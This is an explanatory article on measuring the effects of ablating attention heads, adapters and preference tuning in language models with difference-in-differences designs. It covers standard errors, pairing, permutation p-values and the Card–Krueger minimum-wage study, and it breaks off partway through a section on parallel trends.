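# Ablating attention heads, adapters and preference tuning in language models, with difference-in-differences estimates

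## What is removed and what it is compared with

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a language model does. They cancel the part's contribution while the model runs, usually by replacing its output with zeros, and score the model on some behaviour with and without the part. The ablation effect is the intact model's score minus the ablated model's score. A positive effect means that the part supported the behaviour, but the part may have had no specific role in it, because a damaged model tends to get worse at many things at once. To try to separate a specific role from general damage, researchers use a difference-in-differences (DiD) design, in which they measure a second ablation effect in a comparison condition and subtract it from the first. Economists use the same design to estimate, for example, how a new law affected wages, by taking the change in a region that passed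 the law and subtracting the change over the same months in a region that did not.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then converts the last vector into a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. A standard layer has attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old model that takes little compute to run and that researchers still often use for this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 1,024 heads.

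A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the product to the vector at the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known kind, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat".

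The running state to which every part adds its output is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of what the heads in layer $k$ add. Removing a head deletes its term from this sum.

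Ablating a head alters the stream that later layers take as input, so it changes the head's indirect effects as well as its direct one. Each layer also rescales the stream before using it, a step that Barez and colleagues leave out of the formula for simplicity. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one large term changes the weight of all the others. Some of an ablation's effect comes from disturbances like these, regardless of what the head computed. The second difference should subtract this general damage.

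### Ablation, pruning and knockouts

Ablation is temporary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head and MLP a gate, a multiplier that is normally 1. Setting the gate to 0 silences the part without changing the learned weights. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) automatically checked that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. Some researchers replace a head's output with its average instead of zero. This removes only the part of the head's contribution that varies around that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains.

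Pruning, by contrast, permanently deletes parts of a model, often to make it smaller or faster. The two practices developed together. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer from Google, one at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that most of them contributed very little. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a smaller model, but it is weaker evidence of what the heads do because, as Huang points out, overall performance can survive the loss of a head that did something specific to one task.

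A large ablation effect shows that a part was necessary, but that part may still be far from sufficient. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found small groups of heads whose removal ruined a model's performance in mathematics. When they kept such heads and silenced most of the others, the model also did badly.

Olsson and colleagues compare their approach to that of a neuroscientist who studies patients with an injury to one part of the brain, or who disturbs brain function in animals. They also speak of "knocking out" heads, as geneticists speak of knocking out a gene to see what an animal can no longer do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, classify such methods as interventions, as opposed to observing an unaltered network. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 head ablations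 across 34 transformers. In small models, knocking out induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to go on. For large models, their evidence remained mainly correlational. The biological analogy also illustrates a pitfall of these methods, since a mouse that fails a maze after a knockout may have lost either its memory or its sight.

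### From base model to tuned model

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training that base model further, outputs his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

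Several stages lie between the two. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model trains on example answers, token by token, and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Preference tuning has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the explicit reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer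 relative to the rejected one. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes DPO as replacing two stages with one.

A released "instruct" model has usually gone through all the training stages, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers need the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) from just before that stage, which developers do not always publish.

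Developers can carry out any of these stages with an adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA, the most common kind, adds low-rank matrices to the model's existing ones. Switching the adapter off restores the earlier model because the original weights are unchanged.

### There are usually no "RLHF layers"

Preference tuning usually changes a model's existing weights and adds no layers. The reward model is a separate network that takes no part when the finished model answers a user. There is therefore usually no safety module at the end of the network to remove, although people sometimes speak of removing a model's "RLHF layers".

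It changes them nearly everywhere. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, DPO included. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than a tiny tolerance. DPO left 81.4% of the weights of the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 unchanged, and 95.2% in the 70-billion version. That might suggest a compact target for removal, but the changed weights lay scattered at similar density through almost every matrix in every layer, with the layer-normalisation weights as the one exception. SFT had altered far more, leaving only 6% to 15% of weights as they were. (A count of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour changed, so this does not make SFT the more important stage.)

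"Removing RLHF" therefore needs a definition, because it can refer to several operations. Researchers can go back to the checkpoint from before preference tuning, which undoes the whole stage. If the tuning is stored in an adapter, they can switch the adapter off. They can replace a block of the tuned model's layers with the same block from the base model, as Zhou (2026) does in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. Or they can leave the tuned weights alone and ablate heads on which some tuned behaviour depends. Ablating heads does not undo any training. The heads may have done much the same job in the base model, and ablating them removes the effects of pretraining along with whatever preference tuning changed.

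### Why a single difference misleads

Suppose a tuned model refuses 90 out of 100 dangerous requests, and refusals fall to 60 when researchers ablate one head. The same ablation reduces the model's correct answers on an arithmetic test from 80 to 52. Refusals fell by 30 points and arithmetic by 28, so only 2 points of the drop are specific to refusal, and the head seems to be needed for almost any task. If arithmetic had fallen only from 80 to 79, the difference would have been 29 points, and it would be much more plausible to call this a refusal head.

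Bair and colleagues found both patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating five heads that their search had selected for mathematics lowered accuracy by 40.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 60.2 on a plainer arithmetic test. Scores on general language benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Ablating a single head in layer 1 lowered mathematics accuracy even more, by 81.3 points averaged over the same two tests, but it also lowered scores by 63.4 points on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Someone who tested only mathematics would have taken this head for the better discovery. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence over and over on GSM8K, and on one coding benchmark it returned a function for testing prime numbers whatever the question. Bair and colleagues call such heads "universal" and exclude them from their task-specific results.

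They report these drops side by side without subtracting them. Subtracting the drop on the general benchmarks barely distinguishes the two kinds of head, leaving 49.4 points for the five mathematics heads and 43.4 for the universal head. Subtracting the drop on code instead leaves only 17.9 for the universal head. A likely reason is that the general benchmarks are multiple choice, so guessing earns a quarter to a half of the marks and limits how far the score can fall. These benchmarks would then understate general damage, and the subtraction would remove too little of it.

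### Another task, other components, another model

A difference-in-differences estimate depends a good deal on where the second difference comes from. In studies of language models, it comes from another task, other components or another model.

The refusal example compares the effect of removing a head with the effect of removing the same head from the same model on another task, one that should not depend on that head. Huang does this in GPT-2 small with a copying task, completing a repeated four-word sequence, and an addition task, adding two numbers. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Subtracting the loss on addition left 0.139 nats, so about two-thirds of the effect also appeared on a task unrelated to copying. Roughly 8% of randomly drawn sets of five heads showed a difference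 between the tasks at least as large.

The effect of ablating the same five heads stands out much more when it is compared with the effect of ablating other components. In this comparison, the researcher keeps the task and model fixed and ablates a matched control, which is a set of the same number of other components from the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 such sets. Ablating them raised the loss by 0.051 nats on average, and no set reached the 0.412 nats measured for the five heads. Together, the two results suggest that these heads matter far more than other components in the same layers, and that they matter for much besides copying.

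The estimated effect of an ablation depends on how closely the control matches the components removed. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of ablating selected early-layer components in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The model's accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, but only to 89.4% after a control ablation, a difference of 54.2 points. However, the controls were random dimensions or components from later layers. Bair and colleagues also found their universal heads in early layers, so some of the difference may reflect depth more than the particular components chosen.

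The remaining option is to compare with another model, which suits questions about training, such as whether a head matters more after tuning than before. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the same heads in a base model and its instruction-tuned descendant. It measures their effects by activation patching, which replaces a head's output with the output recorded in another run, instead of by plain ablation. The ten strongest early heads of the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 in the base model. This comparison favours the tuned model because the heads were chosen for being strong in it. A line fitted through the early heads gives a milder increase, with a slope of 1.33. The two models should also be tested on comparable questions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) keeps prompts, metric and items identical and uses only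 items that each checkpoint gets right, so that only training differs.

Few papers use the term "difference-in-differences" for interventions on a model's parts, and those that do are recent. One of them, Zhou's from May 2026, exchanges blocks of layers between models instead of deleting anything. Huang instead calls the contrast between tasks "specificity". *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) uses a "contextual ablation interaction", which is the extra damage on one body of text over another when early layers are disturbed, minus the same quantity for late layers. Olsson and colleagues used an unnamed version in 2022. They score in-context learning as the model's prediction error at the 500th token minus its error at the 50th, so when an ablation changes that score, the change equals the damage late in the text minus the damage early in it.

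## How the effect size is calculated

### The four cells

A difference-in-differences estimate needs four measurements, the four cells. Researchers score the model intact and ablated in the condition of interest, then intact and ablated in the comparison condition. Subtracting within each condition gives two ablation effects, and the DiD is the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{DiD} = \left(\bar Y_{1,\text{intact}} - \bar Y_{1,\text{ablated}}\right) - \left(\bar Y_{0,\text{intact}} - \bar Y_{0,\text{ablated}}\right)$$

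Here $\bar Y$ is a score averaged over prompts, 1 marks the condition of interest and 0 marks the comparison.

In an invented example, a researcher ablates the same head in a tuned model and its base model, and tests both on the same four prompts. The researcher measures the margin, which is the model's score for a target answer minus its score for a named alternative.

| Prompt | Tuned, intact | Tuned, ablated | Tuned effect | Base, intact | Base, ablated | Base effect | Difference |
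|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The ablation lowers the margin by 1.5 in the tuned model and by 0.2 in the base model, so the DiD is 1.3. Subtracting in the other order also gives 1.3, because tuning raised the margin by 2.0 in the intact models but by only 0.7 in the ablated ones. One can therefore read the result equally well as the extra damage the ablation does to the tuned model or as the part of tuning's gain that disappears without the head.

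Researchers should report both effects along with the DiD. Effects of 0.3 and −1.0 also give a DiD of 1.3, but most of that difference would come from the base model improving when it lost the head. The DiD measures a specific effect only under parallel trends, the assumption that without such an effect both scores would have changed by the same amount on the chosen scale.

### The regression form

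The same number comes out of a regression:

$$Y = a + b_1 G + b_2 A + b_3\,GA + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the score on one prompt in one cell. $G$ is 1 in the condition of interest and 0 in the comparison condition. $A$ is 1 when the model is ablated and 0 when it is intact. The product $GA$ is 1 only for the ablated model in the condition of interest, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $Y$ that the other terms don't explain.

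In the regression, the mean for the comparison condition is $a$ with the model intact and $a + b_2$ with it ablated, so the effect, intact minus ablated, is $-b_2$. In the condition of interest, the intact mean is $a + b_1$ and the ablated mean is $a + b_1 + b_2 + b_3$, so the effect is $-b_2 - b_3$. The DiD is this second effect minus the first, or $-b_3$. In the example, $a$ is 2.0, $b_1$ is 2.0, $b_2$ is −0.2 and $b_3$ is −1.3.

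The minus sign is only a convention. When the score falls, the regression coefficient for ablation is negative, but the ablation effect is defined as positive. Some researchers code $A$ as 1 for the intact model, which turns $b_3$ into +1.3, so readers need to check the coding before interpreting the sign.

With only these terms, the regression gives the same estimate as the subtraction. It becomes useful for including further terms, such as the prompt's template, or more than two checkpoints. By default, however, ordinary least squares treats the 16 margins in the table as unrelated observations and gives $b_3$ a standard error of 0.36, about five times what it should be for this design.

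### Why pairing helps

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then measures how far an average would typically move if the researcher drew new questions. Miller's formulas are for the difference between two models' scores, but they also work for the difference between two ablation effects.

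If the tuned and base models had seen different prompts, the uncertainties of the two effects would simply combine. The four tuned effects have a standard error of 0.122 and the four base effects one of 0.071, so the DiD would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.122^2 + 0.071^2} \approx 0.14$$

But both models saw the same prompts, so the researcher can subtract one model's value from the other's on each prompt before averaging. The differences, shown in the last column of the table, are 1.3, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.4, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.07. Without pairing, the researcher would need about four times as many prompts to get the same precision.

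The gain comes from the covariance between the two effects. Writing $T$ for the tuned effect on a prompt and $B$ for the base effect:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T-B) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,B) = 0.06 + 0.02 - 2(0.03) = 0.02$$

In both models, the ablation does the most harm on prompt 2, and prompt 3 is among the least affected. Subtracting within prompts cancels this shared variation. The correlation between the two columns of effects is 0.87, which is high because the example was invented to show the point. In his own example, Miller assumes two models whose scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, pairing then halves the variance, although he gives the reduction as a third. Pairing would not reduce the variance if the ablation's effects on the prompts were uncorrelated between the two models.

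The design pairs scores twice, because each ablation effect already compares an intact and an ablated score on the same prompt. If each of the four cells had its own set of prompts, with the same spread of scores, the standard error would be 0.36, which is what ordinary least squares gives. With only four prompts, and so four differences, the 95% interval for the paired estimate extends 3.18 standard errors on either side, from about 1.1 to 1.5. The usual multiplier of 1.96 relies on a large sample.

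A margin also avoids the noise that comes from randomly sampling words, because the researcher reads it directly from the model's output scores. When the outcome depends on generated text, such as whether the model refuses, this noise affects every cell. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Using next-token probabilities cuts it by two-thirds, the most that resampling could achieve. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) merely to reduce noise, since this can change the average score. In one of his examples, it moves the average from 2/3 to 3/4.

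### Related prompts and the bootstrap

Researchers often write one template and fill in different names, or paraphrase one question several times. Treating such prompts as independent evidence makes the standard error too small. A clustered standard error corrects this by counting the scores within a group as one observation if they are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. Miller compares standard errors with and without clustering on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, clustering by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On a third test, RACE-H, it rose by only about 10%, so the effect of clustering depends on how alike the questions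 in a group are.

In the DiD regression, the four scores on one prompt also form a cluster. Clustering by prompt, with a standard small-sample correction, reduces the standard error in the invented example from 0.36 to 0.07. Clustering usually widens the confidence interval, but here it narrows the interval because the DiD subtracts positively correlated scores from one another.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single regression with a fixed effect for each model and a random effect for each question. With two models, this regression reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates, and it extends to any number of models. Researchers could use it to track an ablation effect across several training stages.

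The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps its four scores together, which preserves the pairing. The researcher then recomputes the DiD, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Huang used 2,000 resamples of the test examples for the GPT-2 heads. When prompts come in groups, the researcher has to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with each question and its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

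Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. It is more useful for complicated estimates, such as a ratio of two effects, but it can mislead when there are few prompts. In the example, resampling the four differences can never produce a mean above the largest of them, 1.4. The bootstrap interval runs from about 1.18 to 1.40, which is about half as wide as the interval based on the multiplier of 3.18.

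### Training runs as the unit

The standard errors so far apply only to the two models being compared. Researchers often want to make a claim about a method, such as that DPO makes a model more dependent on certain heads. To support such a claim, they need to train several models with that method, because training again with a different random seed (which sets, among other things, the order of the training data) might give a different DiD.

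With $R$ training runs, all tested on the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average DiD is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{Rn}$$

The three numerators represent variation between runs, variation between prompts, and variation specific to each combination of run and prompt. Adding prompts shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Suppose the DiD varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. A study of one run then estimates the method's effect with a standard error of at least 0.4, however many prompts it uses, while 16 runs could reduce the standard error to about 0.1. A researcher with only one run also cannot estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and so would not know how large the error was.

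Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured how much results vary between training runs by training BERT 25 times with different starting weights and orders of data. They measured each model's gender bias as the correlation between its associations of 60 occupations with men or women and the actual gender balance of those occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across runs. They then trained each model a little further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. Because they compared each model with itself before the extra training, the fall was statistically significant despite the spread between runs (p = 0.001).

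Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. Their correlation was 0.064 lower than that of the models that had received only the extra training. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the training runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both together. Ignoring either source of variation would therefore have overstated the evidence for a difference.

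They list pruning attention heads among the questions that suit a paired design, since each training run can supply both an intact and a pruned model. Which runs to repeat depends on the claim. To test what DPO does to one base model, the researcher can repeat DPO from that model with new seeds. However, the resulting DiDs all use the same two base-model cells, so any peculiarity of the base model affects all of them. To test a claim about base models in general, the researcher has to use several base models.

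### A third difference

A DiD can be large for reasons that have little to do with the chosen heads. One task may simply be more fragile than the other, so that removing almost any heads hurts it more. Researchers can check this by computing the same DiD for random components and subtracting its average:

$$\mathrm{DDD} = \mathrm{DiD}_{\text{chosen}} - \overline{\mathrm{DiD}}_{\text{random}}$$

The third difference requires eight cells for each random set, although the intact model's scores are used in both halves of the calculation. For Huang's copying heads, the DiD is 0.139 nats and the random heads' average is 0.011 nats, so the third difference is 0.128 nats.

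The random sets also supply a p-value. If $k$ of $B$ random sets have a DiD at least as large as that of the chosen set, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the chosen heads were just another random draw, their set would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ sets, so its chance of coming in the top $k+1$ would be $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Huang's p-value of 0.078 corresponds to $k = 77$ of $B = 1{,}000$ random sets.

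The more obvious formula, $k/B$, gives values that are too small. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example from genetics in which researchers test 30,000 genes, none with any real effect, against 1,000 random rearrangements each. About 30 genes will still give a more extreme result than every rearrangement and get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. Someone who tested each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B against 1,000 random draws should likewise expect about one such zero by chance.

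The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models copy numbers from their written reasoning into their answers, compares heads in a Llama model with random sets of five. With 20 sets, the lowest attainable p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 1,000 sets, the study reports a p-value below 0.001, which is possible only if no random set matched the chosen heads. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B singly with the simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1,024, would require at least 20,479 draws for any head to be significant.

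Drawing more sets does not help when only a few distinct sets exist. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the draws are all distinct and none repeats the original. A single head in GPT-2 small can be compared with only 11 others in its layer. If its effect is larger than all of theirs, the correct p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Drawing from the same 11 heads 1,000 times and putting $k = 0$ into the formula would give 0.001, which greatly overstates the evidence.

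This p-value concerns the choice of components, with the prompts and the model held fixed, so it complements the standard error over prompts but cannot replace it. If a researcher picked the heads for their large DiD on certain prompts, the test needs new prompts, because on the original ones the chosen set will almost automatically have a larger DiD than random sets.

### Correct tokens against random tokens

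In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) explicitly use the regression form and call it difference-in-differences. They study how language models represent true statements internally. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal vectors whether a statement is true. Each probe yields a direction in the space of those vectors, and they ask whether the model's output depends on that direction.

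They ablate nothing. For a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they stop just before "Latvia" and, at one layer, push the vector at the last token along the direction or against it. They record the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, relative to the undisturbed model, and the change for a random ending of the same length. The contrast is

$$\beta_3 = \left(\Delta_{\text{correct}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{correct}}^{-}\right) - \left(\Delta_{\text{random}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{random}}^{-}\right)$$

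where $\Delta$ is the change, and plus and minus mark the direction of the push. The undisturbed model appears in all four terms and cancels out. What remains is the margin between the correct and random endings after a positive push, minus the same margin after a negative one. A change in a margin is thus already a difference in differences, even when researchers do not call it one.

The paper describes $\beta_1$, the coefficient for correct tokens, as their advantage over random tokens before any push. But the outcome is a change from the undisturbed model, so $\beta_1$ is the change for correct tokens minus the change for random tokens under the negative push. This does not affect $\beta_3$.

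Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on three datasets (city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions), for 48 configurations in total. They set the size of the push at one or three times the standard deviation of the probe's scores. The raw $\beta_3$ still correlated with that standard deviation, so raw values were not fully comparable between configurations. They therefore divided $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, which measures the scatter that the regression leaves unexplained, and took the absolute value. They call the result, $|\beta_3/\hat\sigma|$, the normalised interaction effect. They describe it as independent of scale, although dividing by $\hat\sigma$ does not guarantee that the correlation with the standard deviation of the probe's scores disappears.

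To combine the 48 values, they used the DerSimonian–Laird method, a standard way of pooling studies whose true effects may differ. Each value $y_i$ gets a weight that falls with its own sampling variance $v_i$ and with the estimated variance $\tau^2$ of the true effects across configurations:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

If the true effects hardly differ, the most precise estimates dominate. If they differ a lot, the weights become nearly equal.

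| Probe | Pooled effect, smaller push | Pooled effect, larger push | 95% interval, larger push | Significant configurations, larger push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |

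The mean-difference probe, whose direction runs from the average vector of false statements to the average vector of true ones, clearly has the smallest effect. sAwMIL, the probe the paper introduces, has the largest effect, but its interval overlaps almost entirely with that of TTPD, an earlier probe that also accounts for whether a statement is negated. The effects vary widely between configurations. For sAwMIL at the larger push, $\tau^2$ is 0.077, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28 around the pooled effect of 0.439.

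The absolute value discards the sign, so a configuration in which the positive push favoured the correct answer counts as much as one in which it favoured the random ending by the same amount. The pooled figures therefore support the claim that the directions affect correct and random endings differently, but they are weaker evidence that pushing towards "true" makes correct answers more likely. The intervals may also be too narrow, because each model contributes three of the 48 values and some models are chat versions of others in the set.

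### Raw, standardised and percentage effects

A raw effect keeps the units of the score. When the margin is a difference between two logits, these units have a direct meaning, because the exponential of the margin is the odds of the target against the alternative. In the invented example, the ablation divides those odds by about 4.5 in the tuned model and 1.2 in the base model. The DiD of 1.3 means that this factor is about 3.7 times as large in the tuned model. However, raw effects are hard to compare across models whose scores have different spreads.

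A standardised effect is the raw effect divided by a standard deviation, and its size depends on which one. In the example, the effect is 3.6 with the residual standard deviation of the regression (0.36) and 9.2 with the standard deviation of the four within-prompt differences (0.14). A more varied set of prompts would raise the residual standard deviation and lower the standardised effect, even if the head's raw effect stayed the same. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tripled the size of the push, the standardised effect for sAwMIL rose only from 0.350 to 0.439. The ratio alone is not enough to tell whether the raw contrast barely grew or the standard deviation grew with it.

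Percentages are easier to grasp but depend on the denominator. In the example, the DiD is 87% of the tuned model's ablation effect and 65% of the margin that tuning added. A researcher could also express each model's effect as a share of its own intact margin, 37.5% for the tuned model and 10% for the base model, and report a difference of 27.5 percentage points. This difference can have the opposite sign from the DiD. If the base model's intact margin were 0.4 instead of 2.0, its loss of 0.2 would be 50%, and the base model would appear to depend more on the head.

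*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) computes a gain from a model's losses on two blocks of text and reports an ablation's effect as the percentage of that gain it destroys. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing a random set of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. The group included more than half the heads in many layers, so any layer-matched control had to reuse some of them. A control that shared 222 heads with the group destroyed 90.5%. The group's effect was therefore 94.2 percentage points larger than the first control's and 6.6 points larger than the second's. In GPT-Neo, a layer-matched random control destroyed 97.1% of the gain, which left almost no room for the chosen heads to show a larger effect.

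Readers can calculate any of these versions if a paper publishes the four cell means, the prompt-level scores and the number of prompts. They usually cannot convert a standardised or percentage effect back to the original units if it is published alone.

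## When the subtraction isolates the effect

Economists who use difference-in-differences have to argue for parallel trends, because nobody can observe how the treated group would have changed without the treatment. Ablation researchers don't need this assumption for some purposes, but they do need it to subtract general damage.

### New Jersey without its new minimum wage

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Standard economic theory predicts that employers cut jobs after such a rise. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

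| Workers per restaurant | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| After | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Change | +0.6 | −2.1 |

The DiD, taken here as after minus before, is 2.76 workers per restaurant, or 13%, when calculated from unrounded figures. Employment in New Jersey hardly grew. The estimate is large mainly because employment fell in Pennsylvania, so its validity depends on whether employment in New Jersey would otherwise have fallen similarly.

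The effect of the law is the number of workers New Jersey's restaurants had in late 1992 minus the number they would have had at that time without the law. Writing $Y(1)$ for employment with the law and $Y(0)$ for employment without it:

$$\text{effect} = E\left[Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid \text{NJ}\right]$$

Nobody can observe $Y_{\text{after}}(0)$ for New Jersey. Parallel trends supplies a value for it by assuming that, without the law, both states would have changed by the same amount:

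$$E\left[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{NJ}\right] = E\left[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{PA}\right]$$

Without the law, New Jersey's restaurants would then have shrunk from 20.4 workers to 18.3. They actually had 21.0, or 2.7 more. If they would have lost only one worker each without the law, its true effect would be about 1.6, and the DiD estimate of 2.7 would be too high.

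The "before" figures must also be unaffected by the law, an assumption economists call no anticipation. New Jersey had passed the increase two years before it took effect. Any restaurant that cut staff in anticipation before the first survey would have lowered the starting figure and made the law look better for jobs than it was.

Card and Krueger tested whether Pennsylvania was a good comparison by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more, which the law barely affected. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, close to the 2.28 that Pennsylvania's lost. This makes parallel trends more believable, although restaurants that pay well may differ from those that don't.

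Researchers can also dispute the observed numbers. Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records and found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, replied that growth in hours did not differ between the two states after adjusting for how often firms reported their data.

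### What changes in a neural network

Card and Krueger's study is a quasi-experiment, in which researchers take a change that happened anyway and look for a suitable comparison. An ablation study is closer to a factorial experiment, in which researchers cross two factors and run every combination. They can run all four combinations on the same prompts and even observe the effect on a single prompt, whereas Card and Krueger could not observe the same restaurant with and without New Jersey's minimum-wage increase at the same time.

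The researcher therefore measures the interaction between the two factors directly. In the invented example with four prompts, ablating the head lowered the margin by 1.3 more in the tuned model than in the base model. This is true of those models and prompts without assuming parallel trends, and sampling error matters only for generalising to others. If the tuned model was trained from the base model, the researcher can also attribute the difference to that training. With two models from different developers, the researcher can still measure the interaction but can't tell which of their many differences produced it.

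Parallel trends becomes necessary when someone reads the DiD as the head's specific effect, net of general damage. Suppose each ablation effect is the sum of a specific part $S$ and general damage $D$, with 1 for the condition of interest and 0 for the comparison:

$$\mathrm{DiD} = (S_1 - S_0) + (D_1 - D_0)$$

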